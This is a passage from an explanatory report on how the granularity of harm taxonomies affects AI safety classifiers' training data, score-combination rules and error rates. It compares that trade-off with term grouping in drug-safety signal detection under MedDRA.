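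The experiment also does not show that the labels caused either change. Toxic queries made up 31% of the training set with nine classes (900 examples) and 5% of the other (100 examples). That difference alone could make a model more likely to classify a query as toxic.

Much of the accuracy lost with finer classes may be due to having fewer training examples per class. In another comparison by Seo and colleagues, the five models averaged 76% accuracy on eight classes when trained on 1,600 questions. They averaged 65% when the same number of questions was spread over all 21 TACOS classes, or about 75 per class, and 74% when each of the 21 classes had 200 examples. The eight-class and 21-class tests contain different queries, so the 76% isn't strictly comparable. But the rise from 65% to 74% came from additional examples, with no change in the classes.

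*CritICL* (2026) describes a similar trade-off outside safety classification. Its system helps a language model by retrieving critiques of past errors, sorted by type. Of three taxonomies, the one with the middle level of detail worked best, because broad error types made the critiques less specific and very narrow types left too few critiques to choose from.

The HaloGuard report itself lists three risks of a fine taxonomy:

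- **Sparse categories.** Some subcategories may have too few examples. Astroware sets a target number for each and repeats examples from thin ones, which evens out the counts but adds no new wording.
- **Inconsistent boundaries.** Narrow categories have more borders where two labelers can disagree. A plan to burn down a warehouse for the insurance money could be arson or fraud. Astroware tries to fix the border between harmful and harmless by naming the legitimate uses next to each harm.
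- **Label noise.** With more labels to choose from, mistakes become more likely. Astroware relies on simple safe-or-unsafe labels and has another model check the examples.

### Ten prompts per category

Finer categories also make a classifier's performance harder to measure. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in a test, for a recall of 90%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the recall and n is the number of prompts. Here the margin is about 2 percentage points, so the true recall is probably between 88% and 92%.

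If the same prompts are spread evenly over 100 categories, each category has only 10. If the classifier catches nine of them, the formula gives a margin of about 19 points, or a range from 71% to 109%. Recall can't exceed 100%, but the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for so few prompts. An exact calculation gives a range from about 55% to just under 100%.

Chance would also make measured recall differ between categories with the same true recall. If true recall were 90% in all 100 categories, about 35 of them would score 100% and about 7 would score 70% or less. A developer who collected more data for those seven would be responding to random variation. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points in every category would take 1,000 prompts per category, or 100,000 in total.

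This limits one benefit the *HaloGuard 1.0* report claims for its subcategories, that they show where the classifier fails. The held-out test set has 10,451 prompts, fewer than four per subcategory. That is enough to examine individual mistakes, but not to estimate recall for accelerants separately from the rest of arson.

Even short taxonomies can have this problem. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested their seven-category classifiers on a set with 300 prompts for sexual content but only 76 for harmful advice. At a recall of 50%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for sexual content and 11 for harmful advice.

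Fine categories can help people write harder tests, even when each has too few prompts for a reliable score. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated queries about medical advice and self-harm, first from a two-level taxonomy and then from a three-level one. They put the queries to four chatbots and had another model rate the replies. Adding the third level raised the chatbots' average failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8% for medical advice and from 13.8% to 16.5% for self-harm.

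The researchers also ran the self-harm queries through three unnamed safety classifiers. One classifier labeled 56% of the three-level queries safe, compared with 14% of queries written by people. Some of those labels may have been correct, because a query can touch on self-harm without being harmful. A drawback of the third level is that expert reviewers disagreed significantly on it, while they agreed at least 90% of the time on the first two.

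### Fine categories for data, broad labels for output

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using narrow categories to build the dataset and broad ones to label it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeAtlas-VL* for a classifier that judges images as well as text. Their taxonomy has 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories. Language models wrote more than 8,000 short descriptions of subjects and scenes relevant to the subcategories. Another model then compared these descriptions with about 238 million images that the team had collected or generated, and kept the images that matched a description closely enough. Each image was labeled with the broad category of its best-matching description.

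The narrow categories thus helped find unusual images, while the classifier only had to learn the 15 broad labels. A subcategory with few images is less of a problem in this design because its images are grouped with those from related subcategories. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample of 4,500 items correct.

The largest SafeAtlas classifier averaged an F1 of 81.2 on 11 outside tests, compared with 76.8 for the best rival that could be run on all of them. Wang and colleagues found that more data helped, as did using five severity levels instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. They didn't vary the number of harm categories in the main experiments, so how much the 55 subcategories contributed is unknown.

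HaloGuard similarly uses 2,940 subcategories to write data, but its model learns only 75 labels. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a simpler version for a classifier with Russian-labeled training data. It uses 14 harm categories to balance the data and organize the tests, while the classifier outputs only a yes-or-no verdict.

Cruz Filho and colleagues instead made the taxonomy coarser before training by merging 12 hazards into seven categories. They did this partly because examples were scarce and partly because some hazards seemed to share features. Privacy and intellectual property, for example, became a single category for information that shouldn't leak. They kept self-harm separate even though it had the fewest training examples, roughly 1,300.

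After the merger, performance varied widely by category. On the main test set, Cruz Filho and colleagues' DistilBERT classifier had an F1 of 67 for self-harm, 48 for hate and defamation, 37 for the merged information category, and only 31 for harmful advice. The much larger model that had labeled the training data was also weak on harmful advice. They attribute this to their definition, which widened AILuminate's specialized advice category to include other harmful guidance and so overlaps with both harmless advice and crime. More examples may not fix a category with such unclear boundaries.

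Their results also show that a classifier can be poor at categorizing harms but still useful for blocking them. DistilBERT's average F1 across the seven categories was 50, but it blocked 77% of harmful prompts on the full benchmark and flagged 10% of harmless ones. When it missed a harm, it usually labeled the prompt "safe" instead of choosing a neighboring category, so merging neighboring categories can't correct those errors.

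Rare categories need special treatment during training. When Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the extra weight for rarer categories from a smaller model's training, F1 for self-harm fell from 57 to 20, and the share of all harmful prompts blocked fell from 49% to 26%. They didn't train a version with the original 12 hazards, so it's unclear whether the merger itself helped.

A merger also loses information, whereas developers can still regroup a dataset that keeps its narrow labels.

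### An experiment that changes only the labels

The closest thing to a controlled test is Ghosh and colleagues' Aegis 2.0 comparison, in which naming nine rare categories instead of grouping them under "Other" made little difference to the verdicts. But the 12 core categories stayed the same, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer divided the whole taxonomy more finely.

A fuller experiment would start with one set of prompts, each labeled at the narrowest level. A program would convert those labels into, say, 75 categories, then 12, then just safe or unsafe. Researchers would train the same base model on each version with the same settings, repeating the training several times to allow for random variation. They would then compare recall on a separate test set, with each model's threshold set to flag the same share of harmless prompts, such as 5%, so that a model couldn't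 appear to catch more harm just by flagging more of everything.

Researchers would need about 3,200 harmful prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 90% to 92%, if they tested each model on a separate sample. Testing every model on the same prompts would usually reduce that number.

A second experiment would test HaloGuard's method. Researchers would train every model to output only "safe" or "unsafe", using datasets of equal size. They would build one dataset from 12 broad descriptions and another from thousands of narrow ones, each in two versions, with and without harmless twins. If the narrow descriptions helped only when twins were present, the pairing would explain much of the improvement. If they helped in both cases, developers would have good reason to write data from a fine taxonomy, even for a classifier that never outputs a category.

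## How does the hierarchy turn category scores into a decision to block?

A classifier that scores several harm categories must combine the scores into a single decision whether to block a message. The developer chooses the rule for combining them, and two rules can produce opposite decisions from the same scores. Under some rules, the classifier misses more harm as categories get narrower, while under others it blocks more harmless messages as the number of categories grows.

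### Four decision rules

In these formulas, pᵢ is the score for category i, from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold.

| Rule | The classifier flags a message when |
|---|---|
| One binary score | s ≥ τ, where s is a single score for "unsafe" |
| Highest-scoring category | argmaxᵢ pᵢ, the label with the highest score, is a harm category and not "safe" |
| Any category above its threshold | pᵢ ≥ τᵢ for at least one harm category |
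| Summed parent score | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ τ, where 1 to k are the children of one parent |

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses the binary rule to describe OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. A single score may still combine several category scores.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that checks a chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it and outputs a single score, the probability that the reply is unsafe. Astroware organized much of the training data with the same 2,940 subcategories as in HaloGuard 1.0, but the new model doesn't output categories because writing one out after every token would take too much computing time. It stops the reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70.

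The same thresholds gave very different error rates on different benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 5.4% of harmless replies on XSTest-Response but 27.0% on Aegis 2.0. It missed 7.9% of harmful replies on Aegis 2.0 but 30.1% on WildGuardTest. Lenin and colleagues estimate that setting separate thresholds for each benchmark would have raised average F1 by about three points. They kept the same thresholds because an operator can't know which benchmark an incoming message resembles.

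For the other three rules, it matters whether the classifier scores categories against each other or separately. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses both kinds of scoring in a family of small classifiers whose taxonomy has 996 labels on three levels. For the safe-or-unsafe verdict, it uses the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), where aᵢ is the model's raw score for label i. Softmax scores add up to 1, so one label's score can rise only if others fall. For harm categories, it uses the sigmoid formula, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ)), which scores each label separately, and reports every label that reaches the threshold.

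Adding child scores to get the parent's score suits softmax scores, which treat the categories as mutually exclusive. Sigmoid scores allow several categories to apply at once, so adding three child scores of 0.5 would give the parent an impossible probability of 1.5. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the chance that at least one child applies is no lower than the highest score and no higher than the sum or 1, whichever is smaller.

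### One prompt, three narrow categories

Suppose a user asks for a text message that will get a neighbor to reveal her bank login. A softmax classifier gives the prompt a 0.6 chance of being fraud, with 0.2 for each of three subcategories: phishing, identity theft and account takeover. The remaining 0.4 goes to "safe".

With a threshold of 0.5, a rule that sums the child scores into a parent score flags the prompt, because 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. A rule that checks each child category separately lets it through, because no child reaches 0.5. A rule that picks the highest-scoring category also lets it through, because "safe" scores higher than any child, even though fraud is more likely than not according to the scores.

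This problem can occur with only two child categories. If the classifier gave fraud a probability of 0.99 but split it evenly between phishing and identity theft, each would get 0.495. Lowering the leaf threshold to 0.2 would catch the original prompt, but it would also flag a prompt that scored 0.2 for phishing and 0.8 for "safe".

An operator with access to all the scores can add up those of the child categories without retraining the model. A developer can also let the classifier answer with a broader category, such as "fraud" here, and leave the type open. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes classifiers that may stop higher up in this way from those that must choose a leaf.

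It's unclear how many real misses come from split scores. Like the models from Cruz Filho and colleagues, the classifier in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) usually labeled the toxic, spam and negative texts it missed as harmless. Some of these texts may have had scores split across several categories, and others may have scored low in all of them, but counts of final labels look the same in both cases. Adding the category scores before applying the threshold might catch some of the missed texts.

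A classifier can also work from the top down, choosing a parent first and then considering only that parent's children. If it chooses the wrong parent, it can't reach the correct leaf. In *Sound Effects Dataset Unification With the Universal Category System* (2026), a classifier that chose directly among all subcategories of sound beat a top-down version by 5 to 10 percentage points on three of four datasets. The top-down version was weak at choosing the parent, with F1 between 0.42 and 0.52 on the larger datasets. *Breaking Down the Hierarchy* (2025) found the opposite for leukemia images, where a hierarchical model raised F1 for one type of leukemia from 0.52 to 0.93.

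These results don't apply directly to blocking harmful messages. If a safety classifier labels a message "violence" at the first step when the correct label was "fraud", it still blocks the message. The serious mistake is labeling a harmful message "safe", because the classifier then never checks for the narrower harms.

### Ten detectors with a 1% false-positive rate

When each category has its own detector, false alarms can add up. Suppose a classifier has ten detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and it blocks a message if any of them fires. If the errors are independent, a harmless message passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the classifier blocks 9.6% of harmless messages. With fifty such detectors, it blocks 39.5%.

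The overall false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is each detector's false-positive rate and n is the number of detectors. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each of ten detectors could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless messages, and each of fifty only about 0.02%. Thresholds that strict would usually lower recall.

Detectors often make the same mistakes, which changes the total:

| Overlap between false alarms | 10 detectors | 50 detectors |
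|---|---|---|
| No two detectors flag the same harmless message | 10% | 50% |
| Errors are independent | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| Half of each detector's false alarms are on messages that set off all of them | 5.4% | 22.7% |
| All detectors flag the same harmless messages | 1% | 1% |

Some overlap in errors is likely when one model produces all the scores. Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their classifier reacted to innocent uses of words such as "shoot" in photography. In a classifier with many categories, a word like that could raise the scores for violence, weapons and terrorism together. Overlap limits the total number of false alarms, but when detectors miss the same harmful messages, a second detector adds little recall.

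Evidence from other tasks suggests that models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That test compared separate models answering legal questions, so the 87% doesn't measure how strongly one safety classifier's category scores are correlated.

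Classifiers that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compares WildGuard with a method that measures how close a text is to known safe and unsafe examples. The comparison uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On HarmBench, the paper's method had an AUC of 0.99 and WildGuard had 0.79. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the paper's method had 0.63 and WildGuard had 0.98. The paper concludes that the two kinds of classifier have weakly correlated errors. These overall scores make that plausible, but measuring the correlation would require comparing errors on individual items.

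Five small safety models from Cruz Filho and colleagues use the any-category rule, scoring each category separately. They wrongly blocked between 10.3% (DistilBERT) and 25.2% of 600 harmless prompts. A larger student model, which was trained to reproduce the same labels but wrote its verdict as text, wrongly blocked only 3.8%. It also blocked fewer harmful prompts than DistilBERT, 70.8% compared with 77.1%.

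The models differ in size, design and how they produce a verdict, so separate category scores may not explain the difference in their results. If false positives were independent and equally common across the seven categories, a rate of about 1.5% in each would be enough to produce DistilBERT's overall rate of 10.3%. Almost all of the false positives could also come from one oversensitive category. An operator who sees only the overall rate can't tell which category's threshold to raise.

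Choosing thresholds also requires harmless test items. Cruz Filho and colleagues left all seven thresholds at 0.5 because their development set contained only harmful prompts. Tuning on that set would have pushed the thresholds down, since lower thresholds catch more harm and the set had no harmless prompts for measuring the extra false alarms.

The any-category rule becomes unworkable with a very long list of categories. If each of Opir's 854 leaf labels had an independent detector with a 1% false-positive rate, together they would flag more than 99.9% of harmless messages. Opir avoids this by making the safe-or-unsafe verdict a separate task, so its verdict and category labels can disagree.

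### A threat that is also hate speech

Suppose a user asks for a note threatening to burn down a Muslim neighbor's house unless she moves away. The note is both a violent threat and hate speech. Many taxonomies are trees, in which each category has only one parent, and they often put violence and hate in different branches. AILuminate, for instance, lists violent crimes as a physical hazard and hate as a nonphysical one.

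If labelers may choose only one category for a note that fits both violence and hate, some will choose violence and others hate. The category they don't choose loses a training example and an evaluation case. *GSPR* (2025) defines its classifier's output as exactly one category for each unsafe item.

Developers can avoid the choice by putting both harms in the same branch, but the branch's total can then include content that doesn't fit its label. *YuFeng-XGuard* places "threats and intimidation" under hate speech, so a threat to break someone's legs over an unpaid debt adds to the hate speech total even though it has nothing to do with the victim's identity. MedDRA allows a medical term to have several parents and designates one as primary for counting.

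With competing scores, the note about the neighbor might get 0.35 for violence, 0.35 for hate and 0.3 for "safe". Neither harm reaches the 0.5 threshold, and adding scores within each branch doesn't help because violence and hate are in different branches. Adding all the harm scores gives 0.7, which is enough to block the note.

Assigning only one label can also cause a system to miss threats when operators switch categories off. A service that studies extremist writing might disable the hate category but keep the violence category. If the classifier labels the note only as hate, the service won't block the threat.

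Multi-label output addresses both problems. A classifier with separate scores could give the note 0.8 for violence and 0.75 for hate and report both. The operator could then disable the hate category and still block the threat. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that lists one or more categories and gives a single risk score, so it doesn't have to choose one category to reach a verdict.

The classifier still needs training examples with several labels. In the commercially usable data from Cruz Filho and colleagues, only 13 of 25,997 harmful prompts (0.05%) had two categories. Their generative model never reported more than one category. The models that score each category separately reported two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, but the test set listed only one correct category per prompt, so a correct second label earned no credit.

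Tests that accept only one correct category per example can penalize multi-label classifiers. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark with 14 harm categories, reports an average category F1 of 36.3% for PolyGuard-Qwen and 66.3% for the benchmark team's own best model. The paper suggests that PolyGuard-Qwen's multi-label design is the likely reason. This is reasonable, but the two models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple labels.

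### HaloGuard's path from 2,940 subcategories to one verdict

HaloGuard 1.0 has unusually many levels between its subcategories and its final verdict. Its 2,940 subcategories belong to 490 categories, which Astroware reduces to 75 output labels and then to a verdict of safe or unsafe. Each output label combines a verdict with a broad policy, such as "unsafe, violence". The 75 labels would fit a safe and an unsafe label for each of the 29 harmful policies plus one label for each of the 17 ordinary ones, although *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't state this.

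| Step | Example | What an auditor can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| 2,940 subcategories to 490 categories | "Choosing accelerants" becomes "arson" | Whether misses are concentrated in requests about accelerants |
| 490 categories to 75 labels | "Arson" becomes "unsafe, violence" | Whether the classifier catches arson as often as assault |
| 75 labels to one verdict | "Unsafe, violence" becomes "unsafe" | Which harm led to the flag and how close its score was to the threshold |

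The first two steps happen in the training labels. The model learns to produce only the 75 labels, not their subcategories, so an auditor can't recover the subcategories from its output. Astroware can still calculate recall for arson because its data records keep the original categories. An outside auditor would need those records or a new set of arson prompts. Wang and colleagues' SafeAtlas dataset has a similar limit because it keeps only broad harm labels.

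The 75 labels share a single probability distribution, so probability can split among the safe labels too. Suppose a programming question gets 0.3 for the safe label under hacking, 0.3 for ordinary programming and 0.4 for the unsafe label under hacking. The most probable label is unsafe, even though the safe labels add up to 0.6.

Astroware also sets a separate threshold for each label, using data held out from training. It can set a low threshold for a category where a miss would be especially dangerous and a higher one where many requests are legitimate. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a formula that picks the highest-scoring label but doesn't explain how this works with the thresholds. The two rules can give opposite results. If "unsafe, violence" scores 0.35 against a threshold of 0.3, while "safe, violence" scores 0.45, the threshold alone would flag the prompt and the highest-score rule would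 pass it. An auditor needs the thresholds and the exact decision rule to reproduce the result.

Giving a category its own threshold can't separate its harmful items from its harmless ones if both get similar scores. When Li and colleagues measured AUC by category, sexual content reached 0.96, but illegal acts, a parent category that combined five dissimilar subcategories, reached only 0.80. They applied labels from chatbot replies to the prompts, which may have lowered some of these figures.

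HaloGuard returns the verdict along with the highest-scoring category and its confidence, and it can list additional categories. An operator who stores these outputs keeps some of the information that the final step removes. But the category may be much less reliable than the verdict. *X-Guard* (2025) reports that, on 65,086 items in languages other than English, its classifier was 70% accurate on safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 37% accurate on categories.

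Logs that record only the chosen labels also omit near misses. The classifiers from Cruz Filho and colleagues leave out every category whose score falls below its threshold. If one of them gave the bank login request a score of 0.2 for each of three kinds of fraud, the log would contain only "safe".

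## What did drug safety monitoring learn about coarse and fine terms?

Drug regulators also have to choose between broad and narrow categories. After a medicine goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and coders match each report to standard terms. Analysts then look for terms that appear unusually often with one medicine. In *A case report*, Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent (2008) describe how these two jobs conflict. Coders need very specific terms to record a case precisely, but analysts need to group similar cases to have enough reports under each term to find a pattern.

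### MedDRA's five levels

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan all use MedDRA to code side effects. Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues (2019), in *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*, use hepatitis B to illustrate its levels:

| Level, from narrow to broad | Example |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | "Hepatitis B" and alternative wordings |
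| Preferred term | Hepatitis B |
| High level term | Hepatic viral infections |
| High level group term | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders |
| System organ class | Hepatobiliary disorders |

The preferred term is the usual unit of analysis. It groups different wordings of a complaint, so "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking" all become "Pain in hip". Even so, *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario* counts 25,077 preferred terms across 27 organ classes in version 24.1.

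A preferred term can belong to several organ classes. Hepatitis B, for example, is both a liver disease and an infection. Within one organ class, however, a preferred term can have only one high level term, so the high level terms in a class never overlap. The condition an analyst wants to study often doesn't fit inside one of them. Bousquet and colleagues give the example of acute kidney failure, which doctors may report as "renal impairment", "blood creatinine abnormal" or "dialysis".

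To get around this, MedDRA's maintenance organization also publishes Standardised MedDRA Queries. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) explain in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* that each query is a list of preferred terms related to one medical condition or area of interest. The terms can come from any branch of the hierarchy. Experts compile the lists by hand, and Bousquet and colleagues warn that two groups could choose different terms for the same condition.

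### Two ways to miss a side effect

A database of reports doesn't show how many people took a medicine without any trouble, so analysts can't use it to calculate how often the medicine causes a side effect. They compare shares of reports instead:

| | Reports with the side effect | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]. If a side effect appears in 3% of the drug's reports and 1% of all other reports, the PRR is 3.

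Under a common rule, a drug and a side effect form a signal when the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4 and at least three reports list both. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we'd expect if the drug and the side effect were unrelated. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events* (2026) uses nearly the same cutoffs for the PRR and chi-squared. According to *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase* (2025), the three-report minimum keeps analysts from treating a few anecdotes as a signal. A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug caused the side effect.

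Suppose a database has 1,000 reports for one drug and 100,000 for all others, and no report lists more than one of the terms in question. The table shows two cases, with chi-squared calculated without a continuity correction.

| Term or group | Drug reports | Other reports | PRR | Chi-squared | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym A | 2 | 50 | 4 | 4.3 | No, too few reports |
| Near-synonym B | 2 | 50 | 4 | 4.3 | No, too few reports |
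| A and B together | 4 | 100 | 4 | 8.7 | Yes |
| Rare term | 6 | 100 | 6 | 23.6 | Yes |
| Common term | 20 | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Rare and common terms together | 26 | 2,100 | 1.24 | 1.2 | No |

In the first case, splitting hides the signal because each near-synonym has a high PRR but only two reports. Combining them leaves the PRR at 4 and raises the count above the minimum.

In the second case, grouping the terms hides the signal. The rare term has six reports where we would expect one. The group also has five more reports than expected, 26 instead of 21, but five extra reports hardly stand out among 26.

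The PRR of a group is an average of its members' PRRs, weighted by how common each term is among the other drugs' reports:

PRR of the group = (c₁ × PRR₁ + c₂ × PRR₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

For the rare and common terms, this gives (100 × 6 + 2,000 × 1) / 2,100, or 1.24. A group's PRR therefore can't exceed the highest PRR among its terms, and a very common term pulls the average toward its own PRR. Grouping is safest when the terms have similar PRRs, as true synonyms should, because the analyst gains reports without diluting the ratio.

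Both errors occur in real data. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori et al., 2025) gives examples from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of almost 40 million reports. It uses the information component, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, adjusted toward zero when reports are few. A signal requires the lower end of the information component's 95% interval to be above zero.

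Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukemia, can weaken the immune system and so lead to infections. Under the preferred term "respiratory tract infection", it had three reports against two expected, which was not a signal. Under the high level term, which also includes pneumonia and sinusitis, it had 109 reports against 83 expected, and the larger count narrowed the interval enough to produce a signal. The ratio of observed to expected reports was only about 1.3, so a rule requiring a PRR of 2 would probably have missed it at this level too.

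The psoriasis drug efalizumab shows the reverse. It had 23 reports in the high level group for peripheral neuropathies (damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord), against 16 expected, not a significant difference. Two narrower terms did produce signals. Demyelinating polyneuropathy had 10 reports against two expected, and Guillain-Barré syndrome had three against 0.1. Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that no choice of terms suits every question.

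### More useful signals, or earlier ones?

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009) compared broad and narrow terms for 26 drugs in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*. They searched US reports from 2001 through 2005 for signals, running three statistical methods, including the PRR, on preferred terms, high level terms and standardized queries. They were most interested in side effects that had some published evidence but were missing from the drug's US prescribing information at approval, because regulators could have learned something new from such signals.

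These "unlabeled supported" signals made up the smallest share of all signals among preferred terms, a larger share among high level terms and the largest among standardized queries. All three statistical methods gave the same order. Pearson and colleagues conclude that grouping can improve the results, but that it makes the terms vaguer and adds the work of checking which preferred terms produced each signal.

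PROTECT, a large European project, came to a less favorable conclusion. It brought together regulators, universities and drug companies from 2009 to 2015. One of its studies, published by Hill, Hopstadius and colleagues in 2012, tested whether MedDRA's groupings would have exposed historical safety problems sooner. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report Public Summary* (2017) states that high level terms and standardized queries had "no overall benefit" compared with individual preferred terms. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* (2020) mentions separate tests in which grouping could increase the number of signals but didn't necessarily produce them earlier, which it attributes to the groups probably being too large.

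These findings can all be true, because Pearson and colleagues measured the makeup of a list of signals and PROTECT measured time. Suppose preferred terms produce 100 signals, 20 of them unlabeled but supported. If grouping merges those 20 into 10 signals and the other 80 into 30, the share rises from 20% to 25% although analysts have found nothing new. A broad group may also be easier to support with published evidence, since a study of any one of its terms might count. The share also differs from precision, because a signal for a side effect already on the label is correct but falls outside the unlabeled-but-supported category.

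A group of terms reaches three reports sooner than any of its members, but unrelated terms may keep its PRR below 2 for longer. Grouping may therefore speed up some signals and delay others, with little change in the average time to detection, which would fit the PROTECT result.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends judging a detection system by its recall, its precision and the time it takes to produce a signal. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites Hill and colleagues in support of routine screening by preferred term, and says that no formal MedDRA grouping has proved better. It does allow analysts to combine terms that are effectively synonyms. Two terms count as synonyms if the person reporting a single patient's reaction, without a specialist's evaluation, might reasonably be unable to choose between them.

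### Borrowing evidence from similar terms

In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tested a method that falls between counting a term alone and merging it completely with others. It keeps a separate estimate for each preferred term but adjusts it using the drug's results for related terms. If a drug has only two reports of bacterial meningitis but many of other kinds of meningitis, the estimate for bacterial meningitis goes up.

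One version of the method borrows information equally from all terms in the same high level group. Another borrows from terms with similar meanings anywhere in MedDRA and gives more weight to closer ones. This version can connect terms that the hierarchy separates, such as swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye.

The test used US reports from 2015 through 2019 on 69 recently approved drugs. The researchers looked for 2,337 side effects that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had added to the drugs' labels, and counted a signal as a success only if it came before the label change. The precision and false-positive rate for borrowing within a group can be calculated from the other published scores.

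| Method | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each term alone | 50.1% | 16.1% | 25.1% | 0.244 |
| Borrowing within a MedDRA group | 55.6% | 13.9% | 33.1% | 0.223 |
| Borrowing by similarity | 57.0% | 14.5% | 32.4% | 0.231 |

Both kinds of borrowing found more side effects than using each term alone, but also raised more false alarms. Borrowing by similarity did better than borrowing within a MedDRA group on every measure, so the choice of related terms mattered. Its advantage over using each term alone is less clear, because a looser threshold would also raise both recall and false alarms. When Haguinet and colleagues made the threshold much stricter, borrowing by similarity had the higher F1, but only slightly (0.239 versus 0.236).

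Borrowing by similarity also produced signals an average of 1.75 quarters, or about five months, earlier than using each term alone. This average includes side effects that only one method found, for which the researchers used the first quarter of 2020 as the other method's detection date. For most of the side effects that both methods found (812 of 1,167), the signals appeared in the same quarter.

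Meningitis illustrates why the broad group did worse. MedDRA groups it with pneumonia and the common cold as infections with an unspecified pathogen. For one drug, borrowing from these other infections weakened the estimate for meningitis, and the signal disappeared in the second and third quarters. Borrowing by similarity drew mainly on bacterial and aseptic meningitis, and the signal held in every quarter.

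### Why the FDA wrote its own groups

The FDA also reviews side effects before a drug goes on sale, by comparing clinical trial patients who took the drug with those who didn't. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) explains why the agency created 104 groups of its own for this work.

The first problem was that fine terms split up related reports. If one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", coders would probably assign two preferred terms, "Insomnia" and "Initial insomnia". Insomnia then looks rarer in a table of preferred terms than it was. The hierarchy doesn't always group such terms. "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" belong to three organ classes, for nervous system, psychiatric and general disorders respectively.

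MedDRA's own groups also mix in unrelated terms. To count abdominal pain, a reviewer would need at least two high level terms. One covers gastrointestinal and abdominal pains, and the other covers gastrointestinal signs and symptoms "not elsewhere classified". This residual category contains "Abdominal discomfort" but also "Breath odour" and "Hiccups", so leaving it out loses relevant cases and including all of it adds unrelated ones. The FDA's abdominal pain group takes only the relevant terms from each.

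Proestel and colleagues trace the mixture to MedDRA's design. MedDRA groups some terms by anatomy and others by cause, function or another principle, and it has to cover medical procedures and product defects as well as side effects.

Standardized queries didn't fully meet the FDA's needs either, because they may leave out cases that experts presume are unrelated to a drug. For example, the query for acute pancreatitis excludes alcoholic pancreatitis. The FDA includes it, partly because an investigator might blame alcohol for a case the drug caused, and partly because patients with a damaged pancreas might be especially sensitive to the drug.

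More than 80 FDA reviewers helped sort the terms. Each group has a narrow list, whose terms mean the condition is very likely, and a broad list, whose terms only suggest it. For depression, "Major depression" is on the narrow list, while "Crying" and "Apathy" are on the broad one. Narrow terms don't have to name the condition. "Aortic rupture" is on the narrow list for hemorrhage because a ruptured aorta always bleeds. The FDA doesn't expect a result from a broad list to lead directly to regulatory action, but reviewers may use it to request more information.

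The FDA checked the groups using data from 459 trials. For each group, it compared patients taking drugs already known to cause the condition with patients in control arms. For 93% of the narrow lists and 94% of the broad ones, the condition was more common among patients taking the drugs.

This shows that most groups produce a risk ratio in the right direction, but the test was easy to pass. Any risk ratio above 1 counted as a success, and a group unrelated to the drug would pass about half the time by chance. The FDA didn't measure false alarms. It also didn't compare the groups with individual terms, which Proestel and colleagues suggest as future work. Reviewers who find a difference are supposed to check whether one or two terms in the group account for it.

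A group of terms that helps reviewers find a problem may not be the best one for explaining it to patients and doctors. CIOMS (2025), an international council of medical science organizations, has developed separate groupings for drug labels because a label that lists many nearly identical terms can be hard to understand. Coders still record the precise term, and each user combines the terms as needed.

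### Applying the lessons to harm categories

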